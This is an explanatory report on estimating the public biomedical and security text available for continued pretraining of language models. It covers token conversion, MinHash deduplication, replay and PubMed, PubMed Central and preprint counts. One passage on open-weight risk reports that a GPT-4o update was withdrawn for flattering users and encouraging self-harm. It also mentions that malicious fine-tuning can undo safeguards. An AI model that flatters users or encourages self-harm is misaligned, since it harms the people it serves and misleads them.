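# How much public biomedical and security text exists for continued pretraining, and whether it limits what training can add

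## What continued pretraining is and what could limit it

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on a large body of text, usually from one field such as medicine or computer security. It uses the same procedure as the original pretraining, but on different text. Universities and companies use it to turn general models into specialist ones. Anyone who can download a model can attempt it if they have specialist text and the computing power to train on it. Either could run short first, and a group can largely work out which by measuring how much it has of each. The answer may differ between groups.

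### Training on the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list of tens of thousands or more. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, or four bytes. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it differently. *BioMedLM* (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a biomedical model whose own tokenizer keeps "thrombin" whole. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an older general model from OpenAI, splits the word into "th", "rom" and "bin", and splits "immunohistochemistry" into five tokens. Technical prose can therefore take more tokens per word than ordinary prose, and token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable.

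At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the average of −log *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a token given one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. Researchers check progress on text held back from training, since a model can lower its loss on the training documents by memorising them.

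The first and largest run of this kind is pretraining. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. A base model is the starting point for further training. Continued pretraining trains the base model further to predict the next token, now on a corpus (a collection of text prepared for training) from the chosen domain.

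Fine-tuning on instructions or examples uses different material from continued pretraining. The trainer shows the model examples of the desired behaviour, such as a question with a good answer, mostly to shape how it responds. Suryanto and colleagues did both. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 11.7 billion tokens of web text, most of it about security, followed by a much smaller hand-picked set. Then they fine-tuned it on general instruction data and 266,000 model-written security conversations. The conversations came to about 350 million tokens, less than a thirtieth of the web text.

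That ratio reflects a common view of where knowledge comes from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent gains in ability come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, such as refining a model for particular tasks and giving it more computing power when it answers. Both can be true if later techniques mostly make better use of what the model learned in pretraining, though nobody has precisely separated the two contributions. Many writers also use "fine-tuning" loosely, for any training that follows the first run.

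A model trained further on one subject alone can lose general abilities it had before. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the methods, calls this catastrophic forgetting and names it as the main risk of continued pretraining. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing general text into the domain text. The original pretraining data is often secret, so trainers substitute similar text. When Kotha and Liang trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on Basque for *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), they used a public web corpus in place of the model's unreleased pretraining data.

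Replay and repetition both drive a wedge between the text a group has and the text its computers process. Unique tokens are the tokens in a corpus counted once, after removal of duplicates. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes in the run, counting every repetition and all replay. If *U* is the number of unique domain tokens, *E* the number of passes over them (each full pass is an epoch) and *r* the share of replay in the mixture, then

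training tokens = *U* × *E* / (1 − *r*).

Ten billion unique tokens, shown twice, make 25 billion training tokens when replay is a fifth of the mixture. Bolton and colleagues trained their model from scratch on biomedical text only, so they used no replay. They trained on 34.6 billion unique tokens for 8.67 passes, or 300 billion training tokens. Quoting 300 billion as the size of the literature overstates it almost ninefold. The "30%" replay that Suryanto and colleagues report is also easy to misread, because it is 30% of the size of the security text, or about 23% of the mixture before they removed duplicates.

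### Why added text matters once weights are public

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Most releases leave out the training data and the code that prepared it, although people often call these models open source. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not withdraw because there is no reliable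 way to stop people using the copies they hold.

Others can add to the abilities a developer measures at release, and what they can add depends partly on what text they can get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include its potential for harm after malicious fine-tuning. Some developers try to prevent such harm by leaving hazardous material out of pretraining. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which this filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to later acquiring the missing biological capabilities than safeguards added after pretraining did. But Casper and colleagues mention another test, on gpt-oss, in which filtering proved ineffective. They also expect that enough training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, but they leave open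 how much is enough and who can obtain it.

A hospital that wants a model it can run on its own machines and a security team that cannot send its logs to an outside company face the same question. For a given released model, field and budget, would more text improve the result, or would more computing power?

### Data-bound and compute-bound

A training run is data-bound when only more text would improve it, and compute-bound when there is not enough computing power to train on all the usable text. For most of the field's history, researchers assumed that runs were compute-bound. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that earlier work studied how best to use limited computing power and assumed unlimited web text. Training compute is now growing faster than the supply of natural language text, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026),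 so that assumption is weakening. Once text is scarce, additional compute allows only more passes over the same tokens, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026).

Neither label applies to a corpus by itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a field has 10 billion unique tokens of usable text, and three groups want to train the same model on it, each using a mixture that is one-fifth replay.

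| | Small group | Middle group | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens it can afford | 5 billion | 50 billion | 500 billion |
| Of these, domain tokens | 4 billion | 40 billion | 400 billion |
| Passes over the corpus | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

The small group is compute-bound because its compute budget runs out with six billion tokens still unused. Doubling the corpus would only give it a wider choice of text, while doubling the budget would let it train on twice as much. The large group is data-bound because only new text would help it. It trains on the whole corpus forty times, and long before the fortieth pass the model has little left to learn from these documents and may be overfitting, that is, learning them so closely that it predicts unseen text worse. Doubling its budget would only raise the number of passes to eighty. The middle group is near the border between the two. Stern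 and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that, for the models and data tested, training on the same text for up to four passes is nearly as useful as training on new text.

Whether data or compute is the limit also depends on the size of the model. Training compute rises with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a group that switches to a model ten times larger can train on only about a tenth of the tokens with the same compute. A laboratory may therefore be data-bound with a small model and compute-bound with a large one on the same corpus. This is especially relevant to the newest releases. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

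Available text limited some finished projects, and compute limited others. Two teams reported that compute was their limit. For *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) could use the openly available articles in PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical papers. They took three billion tokens from it because they wanted to make one and a half passes over the text and had 20 hours on a French supercomputer. Suryanto and colleagues prepared 46.8 billion tokens, split them into 20 portions by date and trained on the latest five to fit their budget, which left 35 billion tokens unused.

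BioMedLM is the closest example of training limited by data, though not a clear-cut one. Bolton and colleagues wanted to train on about 300 billion tokens, as other models of that size had, but their biomedical corpus held barely a ninth of that. They repeated the corpus without knowing whether repetition would help. Loss on held-out text was still falling when the run ended, so additional computation was still improving the model. They were short of new text but had not exhausted what they had, and much real training is probably in the same position.

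### Documents held, unique, obtainable and new

Estimates of how much text exists are most often wrong because they confuse four quantities: the number of documents in an archive, the number of unique tokens in those documents, the number of tokens a given group can obtain, and the number of tokens that are new to the model.

Archives report their size in documents, which vary widely in length. One supplementary collection that Suryanto and colleagues assembled contains 194,134 vulnerability records from a US government database, averaging 310 tokens, and 9,674 technical standards for the internet, averaging about 21,000. The standards contain more than three times as much text as the records, even though there are about twenty times as many records.

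Removing duplicates reduces the supply further. Those researchers filtered a large web crawl and found about 125 million documents on security, or 89.8 billion tokens. After they mixed in general text for replay and removed near-identical copies, 52 million documents and 46.8 billion tokens remained. Some of that is replay text, so the amount of unique security text must be smaller.

A group can use only the text it can obtain, which depends on who the group is and what it wants the text for. Labrak and colleagues used only articles whose licences allow commercial use. Hospital records are plentiful, but *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) notes that privacy rules keep them largely out of reach.

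The hardest quantity to establish is how many of the obtainable tokens are new to the base model. BioMedLM was trained from scratch on 34.6 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection that other developers had already used in full to train a general model, GPT-Neo. All of those tokens were new to BioMedLM, but nearly all of them would be repetition in continued training of GPT-Neo. This overlap can be identified because the Pile is public. When a developer keeps the training data secret, as with Llama, outsiders have to infer what the model was trained on.

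### Exposure is not skill

Even a perfect count of new tokens would measure only how much new text a model could be exposed to, not what the model will be able to do, let alone what a person could accomplish with its help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes raw tokens from effective information because two corpora of equal size can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty and relevance to the task.

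A close fit between the training text and the test can matter more than the amount of text. When Suryanto and colleagues trained their base model on the 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text, its average on established security tests rose by 1.85 percentage points. When they trained it instead on the hand-picked set of 0.15 billion tokens, the average rose by 3.64 points. Most of that second gain came from two tests. In one of them, the model has to match vulnerabilities to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and the hand-picked set contains that catalogue.

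Training on a large volume of text can also lower a model's average score. After training on three billion tokens of biomedical papers, BioMistral scored higher than its base model on eight of ten medical tests but lower on average, 50.3% against 51.2%. The drop came mainly from PubMedQA, where a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Accuracy on that test fell from 72.2% to 37.6%. Labrak and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with some methods of blending the new weights with the old, which suggests that the training had disturbed how the model answers more than its medical knowledge. All of these tests are written and most are multiple choice, so a good score is weak evidence of competence at a laboratory bench or in a live network.

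Estimating the supply means converting the documents in each collection to tokens, then subtracting duplicates, text the group training the model cannot obtain, and text the base model has probably already processed. Repetition, replay and rewriting by other models turn the remaining text into a larger number of training tokens. The last step is to compare that number with how many tokens the group can process within its budget.

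## How to turn a collection of documents into a token count

An estimator usually starts from one of two figures. A catalogue gives the number of documents, to be multiplied by their mean length in tokens. A folder of files has a size in bytes, to be divided by the average number of bytes in a token. *The Life of a Token* (2026) writes the byte calculation as

tokens ≈ *S* / *β*,

where *S* is the size of the cleaned text in bytes and *β* is the number of bytes per token, about 4 for mostly English text.

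Dividing bytes by *β* is safer when the cleaned text is available, because its size is exact and *β* varies far less than document length. Multiplying the number of documents by their mean length is safer when the only known size covers something other than plain text, such as PDF files, page images or XML, but the result is only as accurate as the mean. The 37 articles in *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of how well models appraise medical research, average 5,675 tokens, and their abstracts average 1,019. In the far larger collection described in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), PubMed abstracts average only about 290 tokens and full articles about 9,700. Applying the CareMedEval means to that collection would give about three and a half times too many tokens for the abstracts and about two fifths too few for the full articles. The mean therefore has to come from a random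 sample of the collection being counted.

Running the tokenizer over the whole collection is better still. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) does this for a PubMed dataset and reports 6,435,414,914 training tokens, an exact count that applies only to the GPT-2 tokenizer.

### A worked example: peS2o

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. One portion, called peS2o, contains 6.3 million scientific papers in 188.2 gigabytes (GB) of text. Splitting that text at spaces and line breaks gives 35.7 billion segments, which are roughly words.

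- 188.2 billion bytes / 4 = about 47 billion tokens
- 47 billion tokens / 35.7 billion words = 1.3 tokens a word
- 47 billion tokens / 6.3 million papers = about 7,500 tokens a paper

The middle figure looks right. It matches the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token, and *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured 1.3 tokens per word on English web text with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. But this is weak confirmation, since both comparisons come from general English and the ratio may differ for scientific papers. The token counts that Kandpal and colleagues publish don't confirm the figure either. Every source in their training mixture, from patents to source code, has four bytes per token, so they seem to have estimated the counts with that rule instead of running a tokenizer.

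Gao and colleagues did count, with the GPT-2 tokenizer, and their rates differ by a factor of two between kinds of text.

| Text in the Pile | Bytes per token | Tokens per GB |
|---|---|---|
| US health research grant abstracts | 5.03 | 199 million |
| Patent background sections | 4.73 | 212 million |
| PubMed abstracts | 4.58 | 218 million |
| Web pages | 4.36 | 229 million |
| PubMed Central full articles | 3.22 | 310 million |
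| Source code from GitHub | 2.27 | 441 million |

At the rate for abstracts, peS2o holds 41 billion tokens. At the rate for full articles it holds 58 billion.

### What changes the conversion factor

Full articles take 42% more tokens per byte than abstracts. Since the two share a vocabulary, the extra tokens probably come mostly from tables, formulas, reference lists and leftover markup, which abstracts lack, rather than from difficult words. These parts are full of digits and punctuation, which a tokenizer breaks into short pieces.

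Chemical and medical names raise the average number of tokens per word. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers for radiology reports, found that a general tokenizer used an average of 2.7 tokens per medical term. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, found a similar rate for words drawn at random from an English dictionary, about 2.2 to 2.9 tokens per word (0.35 to 0.45 words per token). But rare words are a minority in any paper. If a tenth of the words take 2.7 tokens each and the rest take 1.3, the average rises to 1.44, an increase of 11%.

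The choice of tokenizer has little effect on the token count for plain English and more for other text. Gubler found that modern tokenizers beat GPT-2's by less than a factor of 1.1 on English web text, while GPT-2's lagged by 29–51% on code. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers and found gaps of roughly 20–50% between the extremes on essays, technical papers, code, tables and web pages. Tokenizers from the same company can also differ. According to Anthropic's documentation, as reported in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens than its predecessors for the same text. For continued pretraining, the relevant tokenizer is the base model's.

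Security text needs the most care here because it often mixes prose with code. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that o200k_base, a recent OpenAI tokenizer, averages 4.97 bytes per token for English and 3.21 for code. A gigabyte of English is therefore about 200 million tokens, and a gigabyte of code is about 310 million. GPT-2's rate would put the code at 441 million. That rate probably also overstates the token count of full articles, though by less, so 58 billion is reasonable as a high estimate for peS2o but too high as a central one.

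### Which bytes to count

The formula uses the number of bytes left after cleaning, and the share that cleaning removes varies widely between collections. Kandpal and colleagues' filters removed 3% of peS2o, which earlier compilers had already cleaned, and 97% of a collection of wikis archived by volunteers, which shrank from 437.5 GB to 13.7 GB.

With scientific articles, much of the difference comes from what the compiler keeps. XML files contain tags that describe the text's structure, and a byte count of the files includes those tags. For *SciLaD*, a corpus of open-access papers, Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) stripped the tags, discarded formulas and the bodies of tables, and moved the bibliographies to a separate index. Their English papers average about 6,000 tokens, compared with about 9,700 for the full articles in the Pile. The two sets contain different papers, so editing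 explains only part of that gap, but the mean length from one can't be used for the other.

Text from scanned pages includes repeated page headings, page numbers and words broken across lines. When Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, cleaned these up and removed duplicate page scans from 983,000 volumes in Harvard's library, the collection shrank from 242 billion tokens to 217 billion. Recognition errors also inflate the count, though less visibly. When Roberts and colleagues replaced characters in an essay at random, the text took more tokens as the errors accumulated, though it held no more information. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital archive of natural history, shrank from 96 GB to 35 GB when Kandpal and colleagues filtered it for language, length and recognition errors.

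Language filters can remove just as much text. Half of the Harvard collection is not in English. Foppiano and colleagues found that 77.1% of the papers they harvested as PDFs were in English. After filtering for quality and removing near-duplicates, they had 11 million English papers left out of about 20 million.

### Removing near-duplicates with MinHash

Exact copies are easy to find, but two versions of a paper that differ by a corrected typo are harder to detect. Comparing every document with every other is impractical because 6.3 million papers make about 20 trillion pairs. Gao and colleagues estimated that a full pairwise comparison of their web documents would have taken several hundred thousand years. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons.

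1. Cut each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. With five-word shingles, words 1 to 5 make the first, words 2 to 6 the second, and so on.
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the pair. This is the Jaccard similarity. Two papers of 1,000 shingles each that share 900 score 900/1,100, or 0.82.
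3. Pass every shingle through a hash function, which turns it into a number that is effectively random, and keep only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number in the pair is equally likely to come from any of its shingles, so the two documents have the same minimum with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
4. Repeat with many hash functions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used web corpus, uses 112. The resulting list of minimums is the document's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity.
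5. Divide the signatures into bands, in this case 14 bands of eight numbers, and group together the documents that agree on a whole band. Only these become candidate pairs.
6. Check the candidates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) computes the true Jaccard similarity and then the edit similarity, which is higher the fewer tokens have to change to turn one text into the other, and requires more than 0.8 on both.
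7. Join matching pairs into clusters and keep one document from each, as *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) sets out. If A matches B and B matches C, all three fall into one cluster, even when A and C differ more than the threshold allows.

The banding sets how sharp the cut-off is. Two documents with similarity *s* become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which is 56% at a similarity of 0.70, 92% at 0.80 and 98.8% at 0.85. More hash functions make the cut-off steeper and the computation dearer.

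There is no standard discount for duplicates, so any discount is a guess unless the estimator has run deduplication on the collection in question. MinHash removed 24% of the documents that exact matching had left in the web corpus of *Olmo 3* (2025), 11% of the Somali web pages in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), and documents holding 0.2% of the text in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish books and newspapers.

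The method also misses paraphrases, translations and short texts embedded in much longer ones, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). After deduplicating the Polish corpus, its compilers tested 2,944 sampled documents for partial overlap and found that about 6% had at least half their content elsewhere in the collection. Kandpal and colleagues instead kept a compact record of the 20-word sequences already seen and dropped any document in which more than 90% of the sequences had already appeared. This technique also lets through moderately revised copies.

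### Errors that inflate a count

The largest error is quoting training tokens as the size of a corpus. Kandpal and colleagues trained their model on the cleaned peS2o text six times, so their mixture lists 273.9 billion tokens for it, but the text is only 182.6 GB, or about 46 billion tokens. Dividing 182.6 GB by 273.9 billion tokens gives 0.67 bytes per token, which is too low to be the corpus's real ratio because no tokenizer averages less than one character per token on English prose. If the size in bytes is missing, a column headed "epochs", "repeats" or "effective size" is a sign that the token count may include repeated text.

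Replay text is harder to spot because it is real text that appears only once or twice in training. Two signs of it are a total larger than the sum of the named specialist sources and a count that rises after filtering, which should only lower it. For example, peS2o and PubMed Central together supply only 31% of the roughly one trillion training tokens in Kandpal and colleagues' mixture. The rest includes court opinions, patents, code and forum posts.

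A preprint and its published article usually have different DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign), so matching by DOI counts the paper twice. In the healthcare corpus of *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), some documents had several DOIs, and the compilers added MinHash with a threshold of 0.85 to catch them. MinHash will catch a preprint that the journal barely changed, but each changed word alters five shingles (overlapping five-word sequences). If an editor changes one word in twenty, evenly spread, a quarter of the shingles change, the similarity drops to 0.6, and the FineWeb settings flag the pair only about 21% of the time. Searching for near-identical titles with the same first author, dated some months apart, will find more of these pairs.

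MinHash can't detect when an abstract is counted alongside its full text, because a 290-token abstract and the 9,700-token article containing it have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.03. Identifiers can, because the abstract and the article normally share one. Gao and colleagues used the overlap to leave out abstracts of papers they already held in full. The size of the error depends on the counting method. Adding the abstracts' bytes to the articles' bytes inflates the total by about 4%, while counting each abstract as another document and multiplying by the mean article length doubles it. The same error can occur with the separate figures in *S2ORC* (2019), the collection from which peS2o derives, which are about 25 billion tokens of body text and 15 billion of abstracts. They add up to 40 billion within that collection, but many of the abstracts belong to papers that another archive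 holds in full, so adding that archive's total would count them twice.

Units cause a smaller error. Gao and colleagues give sizes in gibibytes (GiB), and reading them as gigabytes understates the text by 7%.

### Reporting an estimate

To check an estimate, readers need to know the collection, its version and date, the tokenizer, the cleaning, and the method and threshold for removing duplicates. The estimate should exclude tokens from repetition and replay, and include three values with the assumption behind each. Here is the calculation for peS2o version 3, which includes papers up to October 2024.

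| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 182.6 GB, after filtering | 188.2 GB | 188.2 GB |
| Tokens per byte | 0.218, as for abstracts | 0.25, the usual rule | 0.310, as for full articles |
| Tokens in one pass | 40 billion | 47 billion | 58 billion |
| Share in medicine or biology | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| Biomedical tokens | 16 billion | 24 billion | 37 billion |

The biomedical share is uncertain because a paper can carry more than one subject label. Medicine covers 39% of the papers and biology 24%, so the share is between 39%, if every biology paper is also labeled medicine, and 63%, if none is. The middle value is the midpoint, 51%. All three values assume that biomedical papers are of average length. For this collection, the token count depends more on which papers are classed as biomedical than on the choice of conversion factor.

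## Biomedical abstracts, articles and preprints

The US National Library of Medicine runs both PubMed and PubMed Central. PubMed is a catalogue of publications. Most of its records include an abstract, but none includes the full article. PubMed Central is an archive of full articles. Researchers also post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, on bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine. The same work can appear in all of these collections and in peS2o, so adding up their sizes gives too large a total.

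### Abstracts in PubMed

Chang, Song and colleagues (2026) downloaded all of PubMed on 3 May 2026 for *A PubMed-Scale Dataset of Structured Biomedical Abstracts*. Of its 40,451,610 records, 28,705,205 (71%) had an abstract. The documentation of *PMC-MAD*, a dataset for training models to write missing abstracts, gives the same share for April. Multiplying the mean abstract length by the total number of records, including those without abstracts, would overstate the amount of text by 41%.

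Age explains much of the gap. The National Library of Medicine's *Number of Citations to English Language Articles* (2023) breaks down MEDLINE, the largest part of PubMed, by year of publication.

| Published | Records | With an abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1975 | 4.0 million | 2% |
| 1975–1989 | 4.5 million | 52% |
| 1990–2009 | 10.1 million | 78% |
| 2010 to January 2023 | 11.5 million | 86% |
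| All | 30.0 million | 67% |

The National Library of Medicine began routinely including abstracts only in 1975. Many later records without abstracts are for letters, editorials and other items that rarely have one, so there is little text to recover. The table accounts for 20.1 million abstracts, fewer than the 28.7 million, partly because PubMed has grown since and partly because it includes records outside MEDLINE. The library's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* lists 5.6 million such records for the 2023 fiscal year.

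The best figure for the mean length of an abstract is still the 290 tokens that Gao and colleagues counted in the Pile. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports a median abstract length of 248 words across 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, with nine in ten abstracts between 148 and 449 words. The median is equivalent to 322 tokens at 1.3 tokens a word, or 357 at 1.44, the rate that allows for technical vocabulary.

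- 28.7 million × 290 = 8.3 billion tokens
- 28.7 million × 322 = 9.2 billion tokens
- 28.7 million × 357 = 10.2 billion tokens

The two higher figures may be too high, because Holzwarth and colleagues measured only conventionally structured research papers published since 2017, and older abstracts are probably shorter. Either way, all the abstracts in the world's main medical catalogue total around nine billion tokens, less than the 11.7 billion tokens of security web text that Suryanto and colleagues trained on.

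Some corpora include only part of the catalogue. *TransBERT* (2026) started from 31 million records in 2021 and kept about 22 million that had an identifier, a title and an abstract. Chang and colleagues removed reviews, case reports, letters and similar items from the 2026 catalogue, which left 23.4 million research abstracts, or 6.8 billion tokens at 290 per abstract.

### Articles in PubMed Central

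In 2026, PubMed Central reported holding 11.8 million articles. Its open access subset, which contains articles under Creative Commons or similar terms, matters most for training. Holzwarth and colleagues downloaded 7,125,722 papers from the subset's 23 January 2026 edition, including both those licensed for commercial use and those restricted to non-commercial use. They did not include a third group, which has no machine-readable Creative Commons licence, so the full subset is probably somewhat larger.

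The openly licensed portion of the papers, which Kandpal and colleagues prepared for the Common Pile, is a starting point for converting papers to tokens. After filtering, it contained 3,829,689 articles totaling 147.1 GB.

- 147.1 billion bytes / 3.83 million articles = 38,400 bytes an article
- 38,400 bytes / 4 = 9,600 tokens an article
- 9,600 tokens × 3.83 million articles = 36.8 billion tokens

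The mean of 9,600 tokens is close to the 9,700 that Gao and colleagues counted for full articles in the Pile. The agreement is partly luck, because the Pile's articles were shorter, at about 31,000 bytes, but their tokens were also shorter, at 3.22 bytes each on average. At that rate, the Common Pile's articles would average 11,900 tokens.

Other measurements are lower. Holzwarth and colleagues found a median of 5,156 words per paper across the introduction, methods, results and discussion combined. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) applied text recognition to page images of 209,500 articles from the open access subset and found a mean of 6,230 words over 7.4 pages, including reference lists and captions.

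| Text counted | Tokens an article |
|---|---|
| Papers from all sciences, without tables, formulas or references (Foppiano and colleagues) | 6,200 |
| Four main sections of biomedical papers, median (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 6,700 |
| Everything legible on the page (*PubMed-OCR*) | 8,100 |
| Articles converted from XML, at 4 bytes a token (Kandpal and colleagues) | 9,600 |
| The same articles at 3.22 bytes a token | 11,900 |

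These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. A typical research paper contains six or seven thousand tokens of running prose, but converting the archive's files and keeping most of their contents yields nine or ten thousand. Most trainers do something closer to the latter, so 9,600 tokens per paper is a fair central value.

At 9,600 tokens per article, the 7.13 million articles in the January 2026 edition would contain 68 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out 6% of their articles based on language, length and similar criteria. If the same share were removed from the whole subset, 6.7 million articles and 64 billion tokens would remain. The low estimate is 45 billion tokens, assuming 6,700 tokens for each of those remaining articles. The high estimate is 85 billion, assuming 11,900 tokens per article and no filtering.

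All three depend on the assumption that papers under more restrictive terms are about as long as openly licensed ones, which nobody seems to have checked. The mix of documents also matters, because only 1.6 million of the 7.1 million papers passed Holzwarth and colleagues' test of being dated, English and conventionally structured. The others include reviews and case reports, and PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* notes that the subset also contains corrections and retraction notices, which can be just a paragraph long. The Common Pile's mean includes such items, whereas the 6,700 figure excludes them.

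A growing share of this text is written with help from language models. Holzwarth and colleagues tracked 379 words that language models use unusually often and compared their frequency with the trend from 2018 to 2022. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", where the earlier trend predicted 33%. Even if every model-edited abstract used the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, must have had a model's help. Combining many such words raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The full-paper figure counts any paper with signs of assistance somewhere in it, and only 32% of equal-length passages from methods sections showed such signs. These papers still add to the supply of tokens, and their findings may be new, but a group that wants only human-written prose would have to exclude text published after about the end of 2022.

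### The rest of the archive

At a mean of 9,600 tokens per article, all 11.8 million articles would contain 113 billion tokens. That is an upper bound on what PubMed Central could supply at this mean, and probably a loose one, because about 4.7 million of the articles are outside the 7.1 million counted above and not all of them are available for text mining.

Scanned back issues are the main reason to distrust the estimate of 113 billion tokens, which multiplies the number of articles by a mean of 9,600 tokens. That mean comes from articles whose publishers supplied structured text, and those are mostly recent. Three quarters of the 1.6 million conventionally structured papers that Holzwarth and colleagues found date from 2017 or later. PubMed Central, however, holds articles from as far back as the eighteenth century. Older items are often brief notes and case reports, and their text is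 available only through recognition software. Recognition errors raise the token count, but the shorter length probably lowers it by more. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of the archive consisted of scans half as long as a modern article, the total would fall from 113 to 99 billion tokens.

Two separately named collections, scanned historical articles and author manuscripts (accepted papers before the journal typesets them), mostly overlap with the open access subset. According to PubMed Central's *Cloud Service* documentation, the subset already includes the historical articles offered for reuse and the manuscripts with a Creative Commons licence. Only the remaining manuscripts are extra. PubMed Central puts the whole manuscript collection at hundreds of thousands, and each hundred thousand outside the subset would add about one billion tokens.

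### Preprints

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that medRxiv had posted 82,011 preprints by the end of April 2026. That is about 1,000 a month since the server opened in June 2019. The current count for bioRxiv has to be worked out from other figures. Digital Scholarship's *openRxiv Launch to Sustain and Expand Preprint Sharing* gives a total of more than 325,000 for both servers in March 2025.

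*PreprintToPaper dataset* (Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr, 2025) covers 145,517 bioRxiv preprints from 2016–2018 and 2020–2022. bioRxiv had posted only 37,648 preprints in its first five years, to late 2018, so at least 105,000 of those in the dataset must date from 2020–2022, or about 3,000 a month. If both servers kept up their pace, they added about 4,000 a month between them and reached about 377,000 preprints by the end of April 2026, including about 295,000 on bioRxiv.

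At 9,600 tokens each, 377,000 preprints hold 3.6 billion tokens. arXiv's 38,424 quantitative biology papers would add 0.4 billion.

Many of these preprints later appear in journals. infoDOCKET's *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* (2019) summarises a study in which two thirds of the preprints posted in 2016 or earlier had done so. Removing two thirds of today's total leaves 1.2 billion tokens, but this probably removes too much. Recent preprints have had less time to reach a journal. More importantly, a preprint is a duplicate only if the estimate already includes its journal version. If the published article is behind a paywall, the preprint may be the only copy a group can obtain, so it should stay in the estimate. If half of the published two thirds are in the open access subset, two thirds of all the preprints remain, or 2.4 billion tokens.

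Matching preprints to their journal articles is difficult. Badalova and colleagues created a "grey zone" category for preprints that a journal had probably published but that had no formal link to an article. The subset also contains preprints. They made up 1.8%, or about 21,000, of the papers that Holzwarth and colleagues analysed. PubMed Central keeps a preprint after the journal article arrives, so the two versions count as separate papers.

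### Text counted more than once

peS2o is the largest overlap. It has 2,435,244 papers labelled medicine and 1,518,478 labelled biology, with some in both groups, and the middle estimate for them was 24 billion tokens. Adding that to the 36.8 billion from PubMed Central would give 61 billion tokens of openly licensed biomedical text. But both collections accept the same licences and draw on the same journals, so the true figure could be little more than 37 billion.

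Kandpal and colleagues' deduplication doesn't show how much peS2o and PubMed Central overlap. Their final training data left out 3% of peS2o's papers and 6% of the PubMed Central portion, far less than one would expect if the two shared most of their biomedical articles and the software had recognised the copies. The software may well have missed them, because the peS2o text comes from PDF files and the PubMed Central text from XML. Headings, tables and line breaks therefore differ, perhaps by enough for a copy to escape the software's 20-word matching. Matching the papers by DOI or PubMed identifier would give a better answer. Until someone does that, the share of peS2o's biomedical papers that PubMed Central lacks is a guess. If it is one fifth, those papers would add 5 billion tokens, and if it is one half, they would add 12 billion.

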